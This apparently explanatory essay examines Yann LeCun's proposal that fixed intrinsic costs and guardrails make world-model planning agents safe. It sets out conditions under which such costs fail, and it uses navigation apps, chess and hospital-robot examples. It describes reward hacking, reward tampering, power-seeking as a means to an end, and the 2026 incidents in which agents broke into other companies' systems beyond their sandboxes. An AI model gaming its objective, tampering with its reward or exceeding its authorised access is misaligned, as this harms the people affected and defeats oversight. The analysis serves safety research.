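# Hardwired intrinsic costs as a safety guarantee for world-model agents

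## Planning agents, fixed costs and what a guarantee would require

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses actions by predicting their results. It has a world model, which is a learned predictor of how the world will change given an action, and a cost, which is a number the agent acts to keep low. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, has proposed that designers write part of that cost in advance and prevent learning from changing it, in the hope that the agent will stay safe however much else it learns. Whether this works depends on how much the fixed part still controls the agent's behavior once the rest of the agent has changed.

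### How a planning agent chooses

In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun described a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes how an agent plans with such a model. The agent perceives the current state, proposes a sequence of actions, and uses the world model to predict the states that would follow. It adds up the costs of those states and revises the sequence to lower the total. After repeating this several times, it carries out only the first action or two, then observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. The planner is the procedure that searches for a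 low-cost sequence of actions.

A navigation app does much the same, except that the driver carries out the plan. It uses the car's position and current traffic to predict how long each possible route would take, then recommends the quickest. A few minutes later it repeats the calculation. The cost is, roughly, travel time in minutes. Researchers who train systems by trial and error usually speak of reward instead, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so a shorter trip earns a higher reward.

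Robots already plan this way on simple tasks. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model that learned from under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the cost is the distance between the model's internal representations of that picture and of the predicted scene. The planner samples action sequences at random, keeps the ones with the lowest cost, samples again near those, and repeats. The arm came within 4 cm of its target in three reaching tasks, in laboratories that the training data did not include.

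That cost sets a task, which the user changes by changing the picture. Designers write or freeze the intrinsic cost in advance, and learning cannot change it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives damage to the agent and breaches of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples of what the intrinsic cost would register. A guardrail cost is an intrinsic cost term for such constraints, meant to forbid or discourage harm. If it only discourages harm, other benefits can outweigh it. For example, if a navigation app adds a five-minute penalty for using a residential street that saves ten minutes, it will still recommend the street. A hard constraint would exclude the street however much time it saved.

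No planner can simulate the whole future, so LeCun's design also has a critic, a trained module that predicts future intrinsic cost. Similarly, an experienced driver knows to avoid a certain bridge at rush hour without calculating how long the queue will be.

Travel time is a proxy for what a driver wants from a route, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, and it is usually a good one. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* cites a Google Maps simulation of Salt Lake City in which the app's routing cut travel time by 6.5% on average. But in December 2017, when a fire closed a freeway in Los Angeles, the police warned drivers against navigation apps because some had led people into burning neighbourhoods. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) suggests that the apps, which had no data on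 the borders of the evacuation zone, may have favoured its roads because they were empty. The apps may have correctly predicted that a car would move quickly along those roads, but a fast route was no longer a good one. Scoring well on the written objective while defeating its purpose is called reward hacking, and a system can do it without malice or even much intelligence.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, isolated this kind of failure in a toy setting. A ball had to reach a goal, sometimes through a doorway into the next room, and the cost was again the difference between the predicted picture and the goal picture. That cost is misleading when the ball is just across the wall from the goal, because the pictures nearly match even though the ball still has a long way to travel. When the start and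 the goal were in different rooms, the planner succeeded in 6 of 25 trials. The researchers then trained a small add-on that changed how the cost compared pictures, leaving the world model and the planner unchanged, and success rose to 24 of 25. The cost alone had therefore been enough to ruin the planning. However, the fix involved training the cost, which is awkward for anyone who wants to hardwire it.

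Predictions also fail, especially when an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. *V-JEPA 2* limited each imagined movement of the arm to about 13 cm because larger movements were relatively rare in that data. This hard constraint is sensible because it keeps the planner where there is some reason to trust the predictions.

### A fixed function is not fixed behaviour

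Fixing a cost fixes a rule for scoring outcomes. It leaves open which actions will score best. In symbols, the agent picks

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\hat{s}_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = P(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

where $C$ is the cost, $P$ is the world model, $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state at step $t$, and $A$ is the set of action sequences that the planner has time to try. Hard-wiring holds $C$ still. Learning changes $P$, and faster hardware or a better search method enlarges $A$. Either can change the chosen plan $a^*$ without anyone touching the cost.

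Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, is a narrow country road that carries perhaps 125 to 150 vehicles on a typical day. According to *You Can Get There From Here* in Communications of the ACM, navigation apps sent 600 drivers down it whenever an accident blocked the nearby interstate, some of them in full-sized buses and trucks towing 50-foot trailers. An app that minimised travel time without live traffic data would have kept those drivers on the interstate. Adding the data would make the app choose Hall Lane, even though the cost it minimises is unchanged.

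Chess is a cleaner case because its objective is beyond dispute. The program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, with the result as its only measure of success. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compared Black's third move in a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point. After a million training steps, two of the networks put 93% and 89% of their preference on a knight move, the Berlin defence. The other two put 89% and 86% on a quiet pawn move. Preferences also shifted within a run. One early move for White quickly gained favour and lost it almost as quickly. The fixed objective did not determine behaviour, even in near-identical systems.

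In chess this is harmless, since winning is exactly what the designers wanted and the two defences are about equally good. A proxy is riskier, because a new plan may satisfy the proxy without serving its purpose. Still, LeCun's scheme is meant to let behaviour change. He prefers a fixed objective to a fixed behaviour because unexpected conditions can make a preset behaviour useless, while an agent with an objective can find another way to meet it.

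### What "guarantee" can mean

In the strictest sense, a guarantee is a mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe systems with a proof that they will always satisfy a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects people are prepared to accept. The proof holds relative to a world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps supports a confidence of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that the specification will hold in reality. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that confidence is only 37% over a thousand steps.

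A weaker guarantee sets an upper bound on the failure rate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts a system as guaranteed safe by design if it is certain to meet its specification or if it meets it with a guaranteed probability. The bound can come from theory or from testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, from which they infer a failure rate probably below one per million miles. (The usual 95% bound would be about three per million miles.) Either figure holds only while driving conditions stay as they were during the test. It would no longer apply if, for example, other drivers learned that the cars always yield and began to cut in front of them.

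A guarantee can also be a design expectation, meaning that engineers expect a system to be safe because of how they built it. LeCun (2024) uses this sense when he lists "controllable & safe" systems among his aims, "by design, not by fine-tuning". In his more recent slides, *World Models*, LeCun (2026) states that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints", but he gives neither a proof nor a failure rate there. Most engineering starts from such an expectation, and it can be well founded, but it is only as strong as the reasons behind it.

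It may be possible to make the expectation firmer. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned world models that engineers can also analyse formally, so that guarantees can be updated as the agent keeps learning. This is a research programme, and it starts from a low level. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by the safety they could support, and a trained black-box simulator ranks at 1, just above having no world model.

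Hard-wiring by itself ensures only that the scoring rule will not drift and that, if the planner searches well, the agent will pick the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Safe conduct requires further conditions.

### Five conditions for a binding cost

A cost is binding if it still determines what the agent does in the way its designers intended. For a fixed cost to stay binding as the agent's abilities and knowledge grow, five conditions must hold, and the failure of any one can make the others ineffective. The later questions cover the conditions in this order.

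1. The cost measures what its designers intended. Dalrymple and colleagues regard it as difficult to write down an objective for an open-ended task without leaving a substantial gap between what people specified and what they meant. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether a piece of advice does harm depends on all sorts of facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about the borderline cases. A designer who hard-wires the cost has to settle such matters in advance.

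2. It goes on measuring that as the world model changes. When the agent plans, the cost scores the world model's predictions, so its meaning depends on how the model represents things. Freezing the model as well would avoid the problem, but only by giving up growth in ability. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide range of many-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that better performance or longer goals demand a more accurate one. The proof assumes a finite, fully visible environment whose rules stay the same. Take an agent that does at least half as well as the best possible one on every goal of up to 101 successive sub-goals. On an event with even odds, its model can be off by at most 0.1. On an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the same formula allows an error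 of 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the model may leave the event out altogether. Rare accidents are just what a guardrail cost is for.

3. It decides what the agent does. Planning is slow, and LeCun's design therefore includes a reactive policy, a trained module that outputs an action directly, without planning. In that mode the agent consults neither the world model nor the cost before it acts. Even when it does plan, the critic's learned estimates stand in for whatever lies beyond the planner's horizon. A fixed term can sit untouched in the software while trained modules make most of the decisions.

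4. It withstands stronger search. A better planner tries more plans, and some of the additional ones may have a low cost for reasons nobody foresaw. Road traffic has already gone through a small version of this. Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, analysed 90 news reports of trouble caused by navigation technology, and 59 of them raised the issue of traffic redirected onto residential streets or shortcuts. (The researchers selected reports of trouble, so the share does not show how often the apps cause any.) One of the reports observed that shortcuts used to spread by word of mouth and that the Waze app had made them permanent routes. Drivers had always wanted to save time. It did little damage while few of them could find the back streets.

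5. Neither the cost nor its inputs are open to tampering, which means lowering the measured cost by changing the cost function or the information it receives. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system rewarded through human feedback might do best by taking control of the reward mechanism instead of doing what the humans wish. LeCun's paper rules out changes to the intrinsic cost, whether by learning or from outside. Protecting the inputs is a separate job, because anything that can act on the world can act on what the sensors pick up. The city of Berkeley, California, put giant flowerpots in intersections to slow the traffic. The lower speeds reached the navigation apps as data, and the apps lost interest in those streets. Nobody had altered a line of the routing code.

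## The case for fixed costs: LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun posted his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* on OpenReview in June 2022. He claims no priority for its ideas and credits almost all of them to others. He opens by asking how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do. The abstract does not mention safety, and the fixed cost in the paper serves mainly to give the agent its motives. Over the next four years, LeCun made that cost central to a public argument that designers can build AI systems to be safe from the start.

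### Six modules

The agent in LeCun's paper has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of imagined actions. The cost module turns a state into one number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs. The actor chooses actions and contains both the planner and the reactive policy. The configurator sets up the other five for the task at hand, for example by making perception look for small metal objects when the task is to find a key.

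LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, for the world model. It compresses sensor data into an abstract representation and predicts only the next representation, rather than every pixel of the next camera image. A model of a windy street can therefore follow the cars without forecasting how each leaf will move. The cost module takes these representations as input, for both the present and predicted futures.

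Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in a module's output would alter the cost. The planner can use this to adjust a proposed action slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, then calculate again. This may be of little use when the cost changes in jumps or the agent has only a few actions to choose from. For those cases, LeCun proposes search methods like those in game-playing programs instead.

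For long tasks, LeCun stacks one planner on another. The upper planner works in coarse steps, and each step sets a condition for the lower planner to meet. A hospital robot delivering medicine might plan to reach the lift, then the third floor, then the ward. The distance to the lift becomes a cost for the lower planner, which searches for wheel movements that reduce it. Because the agent produces this cost itself, the design needs some other part of the cost to stay fixed.

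### The fixed half of the cost

LeCun writes the cost of a state $s$ as the sum of an intrinsic cost $IC$ and a trainable cost $TC$, which is the critic. Each of these is a weighted sum of separate terms:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

$$IC(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

Each $IC_i$ is a drive the designers write in advance, and each $TC_j$ is a term the agent learns. The configurator adjusts the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ so that the agent can focus on different things at different times.

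For a robot, LeCun suggests intrinsic cost terms that penalize excessive force on its body, exposure to dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity, heavy power consumption and a low battery. Other terms would help it learn or do its job. A legged robot's cost could fall when it stands up. A curiosity term would reward new situations, and another would reward actions that have a visible effect on the world. He also lists social drives, under which human company and praise lower the cost and human pain raises it. Wielding a dangerous tool could itself raise the cost.

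Some of these drives are much easier to write than others. An overload term needs a force sensor and a threshold, whereas a term for human pain needs some way of recognising pain. The terms for battery charge and visible effects give the robot aims unrelated to protecting people, and somebody has to decide how to weigh those aims against the guardrails.

LeCun says in a single sentence that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "behavioral collapse" or "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not elaborate, but the worry is presumably that if training could adjust the drives, the easiest way to lower the cost of an overload might be to stop registering overloads, and the robot would then strain its arm until it broke. He also rules out changes from outside, so an owner who finds the guardrails inconvenient may not change them either.

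However, the ban covers only the terms $IC_i$, so the configurator can still change the weights $u_i$. LeCun warns that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including safety guardrails, "difficult to control". He therefore suggests that simple reweighting may suit the intrinsic cost and reserves more flexible methods for the critic. Even simple reweighting could reduce a guardrail's weight to near zero while leaving its term in place.

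### The trainable half

The critic learns from the short-term memory, where the intrinsic cost module stores a time, a state and the intrinsic cost of that state. In training, the critic retrieves an earlier state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost at a later time $\tau+\delta$. It then changes its own parameters to reduce the squared difference between that cost and its prediction:

$$L = \lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

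Suppose the hospital robot has entered the lift lobby ten times. On four visits it came too close to somebody a few seconds later, at an intrinsic cost of 10, and on the other six the later cost was zero. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average, 4. The robot's planner can then treat the lobby as mildly costly without simulating the crowd.

The critic extends the reach of the fixed cost. Its training targets come from the intrinsic cost, so the agent can learn a lot about which situations lead to trouble without changing what counts as trouble. If the designers are right, experience should make the agent more careful in situations that call for it.

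A critic that predicts the average future cost can obscure rare disasters, though. An accident with a cost of 1,000 that follows one visit in 10,000 adds only 0.1 to the prediction, and the robot may never have seen one. LeCun notes that a more complex critic could predict the whole distribution of future costs, which would include the disaster if the memory contained an example. The critic also lets the configurator use a learned cost to direct the agent towards subgoals. A term that measures whether a nut is on its screw does not predict pain or hunger, so this part of the trainable critic is less closely tied to the intrinsic cost.

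(Taken literally, the equations also count some costs twice. The planner adds up $C$ at every step, so it includes the intrinsic cost of a later step directly and again in the critic's earlier forecast of it. Planning programs usually avoid this by adding the critic's estimate only at the last step, and the same repair would work here.)

### A robot meets a person

Suppose the same robot is in a narrow corridor with a person walking towards it. It can squeeze by or wait for the person to pass. The designers have written a guardrail term for proximity, with a weight of 10, that is 1 if the robot passes uncomfortably close to someone and 0 otherwise. Delay is part of the task objective.

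The actor proposes each plan in turn, the world model predicts what would follow, and the cost module adds up the scores:

| Plan | Delay cost | Proximity | Proximity cost (weight 10) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Squeeze by | 4 | 1 | 10 | 14 |

The robot waits, although nobody wrote a rule about waiting for people in corridors. In a wider corridor, the same cost would lead it to drive on, because it could pass at a comfortable distance. The proximity term would stay at zero, and driving on would have a cost of 4. LeCun wants the designers to specify what is bad about a close pass and the planner to work out what to do about it in corridors the designers have never seen.

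The example assumes that the robot knows what the person will do. Suppose instead that the world model gives an even chance that the person will step aside. Squeezing by then has a cost of either 4 or 14, with an average of 9, and a planner that minimises the average will drive on. With these numbers, it would wait only if the predicted chance of a close pass were above 80%. The same cost that looked cautious in the table therefore makes the robot rather bold for a hospital when the person's movements are uncertain.

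LeCun notes that each uncertain event multiplies the possible futures. With $k$ possible outcomes at each of $t$ steps, there are $k^t$ futures, so the planner has to sample or prune them. He suggests that it could then minimise a combination of the average cost and its variance, which measures how widely the cost varies. In the corridor, the variance of squeezing by is 25. If the planner adds a fifth of the variance to the average, the cost of squeezing by is 14 again and the robot waits. Choosing that fraction is as much a safety decision as choosing the weight on the proximity term.

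Planning like this ties up the agent's only world model, which can handle just one task at a time. The paper therefore describes a way to turn plans into habits. The agent stores the actions it planned in a situation and trains its reactive policy to produce similar actions directly. After enough practice in corridors, the robot waits for people without predicting anything. The guardrail shaped the plans that the policy learned from, but the robot does not check the guardrail when it acts from habit.

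### From a design for learning to an argument about safety

By 2023 LeCun was lecturing on this design under the name "Objective-Driven AI". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes one of these lectures, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which he presented the design as a way to make AI safe and steerable. He expected machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, so his safety claim did not depend on AI staying weak. He repeated the claim in his 2024 slides, promising safety "by design, not by fine-tuning".

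Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a February 2025 talk in Paris in which LeCun explained that Meta, his employer at the time, preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI) to "artificial general intelligence" because human intelligence is quite specialised. The systems he described would learn world models from sensory input and plan their actions, possibly at several levels, to fulfil an objective.

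LeCun made his plainest statement about guardrails in August 2025, in a LinkedIn reply to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him. Hinton had proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts so that they would care for people even after AI surpassed them. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reported that LeCun regarded this as a simplified version of his own proposal, which was to hardwire AI systems so that they could act only towards objectives that people give them, "subject to guardrails". He compared these fixed objectives and guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals, and agreed with Hinton that evolution had hardwired parents to protect their young.

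LeCun considered two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and said safety would also need many simple ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two of his examples: a robot should not run people over or swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

The kitchen-knife rule is easy to picture as a cost. The designers need the arm's position and speed, the distance to the nearest person and some way of detecting the knife. Submission is harder because the designers must say whose orders count and what the robot should do when two people disagree. The 2022 lists of drives include empathy but not submission. They describe empathy as a lower cost when the robot perceives joy in people nearby and a higher cost when it perceives their pain, but looking joyful is not a very good proxy for being well.

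The post also differs from the 2022 equations in how it treats guardrails. In mathematics, minimising a cost "subject to" a condition makes the condition a hard constraint, so the robot would never squeeze past the person. In the equations, a guardrail is one term in a weighted sum, so with the numbers above the robot squeezes past as soon as the cost of waiting exceeds 14. A LinkedIn post needn't draw this distinction, and LeCun may well intend some mixture of the two. But much of the reassurance in his public statements comes from describing guardrails as constraints, and the published architecture treats them as weighted costs.

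### The argument for safety

LeCun's argument starts from a weakness in how developers control chatbots' behaviour. A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the answers they want. Fine-tuning makes harmful answers less likely, but it adds no step to check an answer against a rule before the system gives it. An unusual request can still trigger the behaviour that the training was meant to suppress.

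He made this point in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, he acknowledged that users can get round the restrictions on language models with specially worded prompts, and he doubted that fine-tuning alone could fully control the models. He expected future objective-driven systems to assess safety constraints before acting. 박 (2026) reported in a Korean news article, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, that he also said that day that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The two statements are compatible if he means that fine-tuning works most of the time.

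The difference matters most when somebody is trying to cause harm. Suppose a user tells the hospital robot to hurry and invents a story about why people in the corridor do not count. A fine-tuned robot has learned a tendency to be careful, which the story may weaken. In LeCun's design, the user can change the task but not the proximity term. That term still measures distance, because the story is not one of its inputs, and the planner still adds it to the total cost.

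Developers can get part of this benefit without adopting his architecture, for example by putting a separate filter between a language model and its users. A planner, however, scores the predicted effects of an action as well as the action itself. LeCun argued in Seoul that any system that acts needs "the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions", and asked how anyone could otherwise make sure that it would act safely (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Prediction does seem necessary for this kind of safety, since a robot that cannot predict where its arm will be in half a second cannot avoid hitting someone with it. But it is not sufficient, because a robot that predicted perfectly could still hit someone.

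LeCun distinguishes four ways to specify what an agent does. Programmers can write each behaviour and its triggers, write an objective and let the agent find behaviour that meets it, train the agent to copy an expert, or have it infer the expert's goal from the expert's behaviour. He prefers writing an objective to writing behaviours, partly because it is much less work for designers. A list of rules for every corridor, trolley and wheelchair would be very long and would still miss cases such as a person on crutches, whereas the proximity term covers them all. Writing an objective is still not easy, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that LeCun's paper leaves the problem of writing a safe intrinsic cost unsolved.

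LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a desire for power. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quotes LeCun's tweet that most people "have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves". Political and military leaders have advisers who are smarter than they are, and most of those advisers remain advisers. In his account, people seek dominance or submit to it because evolution gave them those drives, and a machine would have only the drives its designers wrote. If that is right, the designers of a very capable agent can give it a drive to submit and no drive to dominate. The argument does not cover an agent that gathers power as a means to some harmless objective, which is what worries his critics most.

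The last part of the argument is that the first intrinsic cost does not have to be perfect, because designers will have time to correct it. LeCun has long compared AI with the turbojet, which is now extremely reliable although nobody began with a general proof that it was safe. Engineers built engines, found out how they failed and redesigned the parts. 박 reports that LeCun went further in Seoul, claiming that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He added that AI evolves gradually and in many fields at once, so an overwhelmingly powerful system could not appear suddenly. Under this approach, if a robot satisfies the proximity term but still frightens patients, its designers can add a term for speed in the next version.

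This works well for robots in hospital corridors, where a failure is usually visible and the hospital can recover from it. It works less well when the agent conceals the failure or nobody can reverse it. The turbojet argument also depends on people improving the intrinsic cost, yet the 2022 paper forbids outside changes to it. Designers could presumably do both by fixing the cost for each agent's lifetime and revising it between generations, but every robot with a faulty guardrail would then keep the fault until it was replaced. If owners could update the guardrail sooner, somebody else might be able to change it by the same route.

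### The rogue agents of 2026

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was one of a series of incidents that year that publicly tested LeCun's confidence. Forlini (2026) asked him about such cases in an interview for Fortune, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor human oversight and bad system design. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He added that their developers should have confined them in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, but that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

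He gave much the same explanation in Seoul for AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms. 金融界 reported that he blamed flaws in the sandboxes and companies that deployed agents without enough computer security expertise. He expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders usually have more resources and can share what they learn more openly.

LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented some of this. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had also named the labs' weak grasp of security as a main source of danger. But LeCun does not discuss what his explanation implies for his own proposal. An agent that does exactly what somebody asked, and breaks into another company on the way, has pursued an objective that left out something important. Objective-driven systems could fail in the same way. Guardrails are supposed to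 protect them, but here the guardrail would have to assign a cost to unauthorised access.

That term is harder to write than the one for proximity. A robot can measure its distance from a person, but a computer that answers a request looks much the same whether or not its owner would have agreed to it. Authorisation depends on contracts, custom and sometimes what an administrator did not think to forbid. A designer could instead give the agent a list of permitted machines and rule out all others. That would be a sandbox written as a cost, and its safety would depend on the quality of the list.

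Unlike any cost inside the agent, an external sandbox can contain the agent even when the designers have written the wrong cost. LeCun's explanation of the incidents therefore supports combining fixed costs with external containment better than it supports fixed costs alone.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist. He now chairs AMI Labs, a name he had already used in Paris. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding. AMI Labs is developing JEPA world models, and Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, describes its market as industry. In June 2026, the company's website mentioned process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare.

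AMI Labs emphasizes safety when describing itself. It wants to build systems that are "controllable and safe", and it explains that world models allow an agent to plan its actions "subject to safety guardrails". This is again the language of constraints. On its website, the company does not explain who will write the guardrails, whether they will be fixed, or what happens when one conflicts with a task. It promises open publications and open-source software, but its website listed no papers in June.

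According to Tech Times, preprints from researchers around LeCun in late May 2026 strengthened the theoretical case for JEPA but showed that current models remain brittle. Brittleness matters for safety as well as performance because the planner applies the guardrail to the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot's arm will stop short of a person, the proximity term is zero.

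Neither the website nor LeCun's remarks in Seoul describe a working system with the 2022 intrinsic cost module. In October he still described agents that check safety constraints before acting as a future development. 金融界 reported that he acknowledged building them would not be simple but considered it a solvable engineering problem. Planners built on JEPA do exist, including the one that controls the robot arm in *V-JEPA 2*, but the cost that guides the arm is its distance from a goal image. The system has no set of drives and no critic that has learned to anticipate them.

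In the 2022 paper, LeCun wrote that he expected the work to take many years and did not know whether all the flaws in the design could be fixed within it. He called the configurator "the most mysterious" module because he could not say how it would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals. The configurator also sets the weights on the guardrails.

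## The case for costs that can be satisfied: homeostatic drives

Only some of the drives LeCun suggests for a robot can be satisfied. A robot with a full battery gains nothing from charging it further, but a robot with a curiosity drive can always look for another new situation. Some safety researchers argue that designers should prefer homeostatic drives, which are fixed costs that grow with distance from a set point, the level at which the agent has enough, and vanish when the agent reaches it. They consider these drives safer because an agent at its set point has no reason to do more.

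A hospital refrigerator for vaccines shows the appeal of a cost that can be satisfied. Many vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C, and freezing ruins some of them. A controller that aims at 5 °C cools the refrigerator only when it is too warm, whereas one that treated colder as always better would ruin the vaccines that can't be frozen.

Many guardrails can already be fully satisfied. For example, the cost of coming too close to people is zero when nobody is near. The proposal therefore matters most for the costs that motivate an agent to act.

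### From need to reward

In his 1943 book *Principles of Behavior*, the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a bodily need such as hunger creates a drive, and that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces the drive. Under this drive-reduction theory, an animal that finds food by pressing a lever presses it again because the food relieved its hunger.

Hull's theory offered a way to avoid a circular definition of reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) points out that behaviourists held that animals seek reward but could define reward as whatever animals seek. A physiologist, by contrast, can measure a shortage of glucose without watching what the animal does next. Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, until critics had collected too many animal experiments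 that it could not explain.

One difficulty for Hull's theory was that money, or a light that signals food, can be rewarding without reducing any need. Keramati and Gutkin dealt with this by combining the theory with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent learns that the light leads to food, so the light takes on some of the food's value.

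Their model describes the body as a list of $N$ quantities, such as temperature and blood glucose. At time $t$ the quantity $h_{i,t}$ has some distance from its set point $h_i^*$. The drive $D$ combines these distances, and the reward $r_t$ is the fall in the drive from one step to the next:

$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| h_i^* - h_{i,t} \right|^n}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

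$H_t$ stands for the whole list. Raising the distances to the power $n$ makes one large deviation count for more than several small ones, and the $m$-th root partly reverses this. Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$, which makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal and makes the agent avoid gambles that might leave it far from its set point.

Take a single quantity, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. The drive is then the square of the deviation. Suppose a meal raises the agent's energy level by 2 units:

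| Level before the meal | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 below the set point | 1 below | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 below the set point | 1 above | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At the set point | 2 above | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Under a homeostatic cost, the same meal can be rewarding, neutral or punishing, depending on how hungry the agent is. A planner with this cost would stop eating when full, without a separate rule.

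That depends on calculating the reward properly, though. In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) use a similar squared measure to model the brain's reward system, then simplify the reward to the deficit multiplied by the size of the meal. For an agent 1 unit short, the full formula gives the 2-unit meal a value of zero, as in the table, but the simplified one gives it a value of 2 because it ignores the overshoot. The simplification is harmless in a model of small rewards, but an agent built with it would overeat whenever it was nearly full.

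With two needs, the choice of $n$ and $m$ can make one need reduce the value of meeting the other. If the agent is 3 units short of water as well as food, the first meal in the table is worth only about 3.7 instead of 8. Keramati and Gutkin count this in the model's favour, because strong needs do crowd out others in animals. In a robot, the same effect could weaken a guardrail. Suppose one of the quantities measures intrusion on people's space, with a set point of zero. An intrusion of 1 unit raises the drive by 1 when the robot has no other needs. When its battery is 3 units low, the same intrusion raises the drive only from 9 to about 9.06, so the guardrail would have little effect. Designers can avoid this by setting $m = 1$ and $n = 2$, so that the squared deviations simply add up and the intrusion always raises the drive by 1.

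### Why the agent has to discount

Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem concerns an agent that discounts the future, meaning that it multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. They prove that, for such an agent, collecting the most reward and staying closest to the set point require the same behaviour. For any path that ends at the set point after $w$ steps,

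$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

Each deviation along the way enters the total reward twice. It is subtracted when the agent arrives and added back one step later, when the agent leaves, but by then it is worth only $\gamma$ times as much. The agent therefore loses a fraction $1-\gamma$ of every deviation it passes through. Since the starting drive $D(H_0)$ is fixed, the path with the highest total reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of deviations.

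Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the last term disappears. The total reward is then the same for every path to the set point, however dangerous. Suppose the agent in the table starts 3 units short. It can eat 2 units and then 1, for rewards of 8 and 1. Or it can first let its level fall to 5 units short, then eat 4 units and then 1, for rewards of −16, 24 and 1. Both paths total 9, although the second might kill an animal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct path earns 8.9 and the detour about 6.4, so discounting gives the agent a reason to eat now.

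By the same arithmetic, an agent gains nothing by starving itself in order to enjoy its food, even though eating is rewarding only when it is hungry. It loses 9 in going from the set point to 3 units short, and gains 9 by eating its way back. Without discounting it breaks even, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it has a net loss of 0.9. This result depends on penalizing the agent for rises in the drive. If designers rewarded falls and ignored rises, the agent would gain 9 on every round and would do well to starve itself as often as possible.

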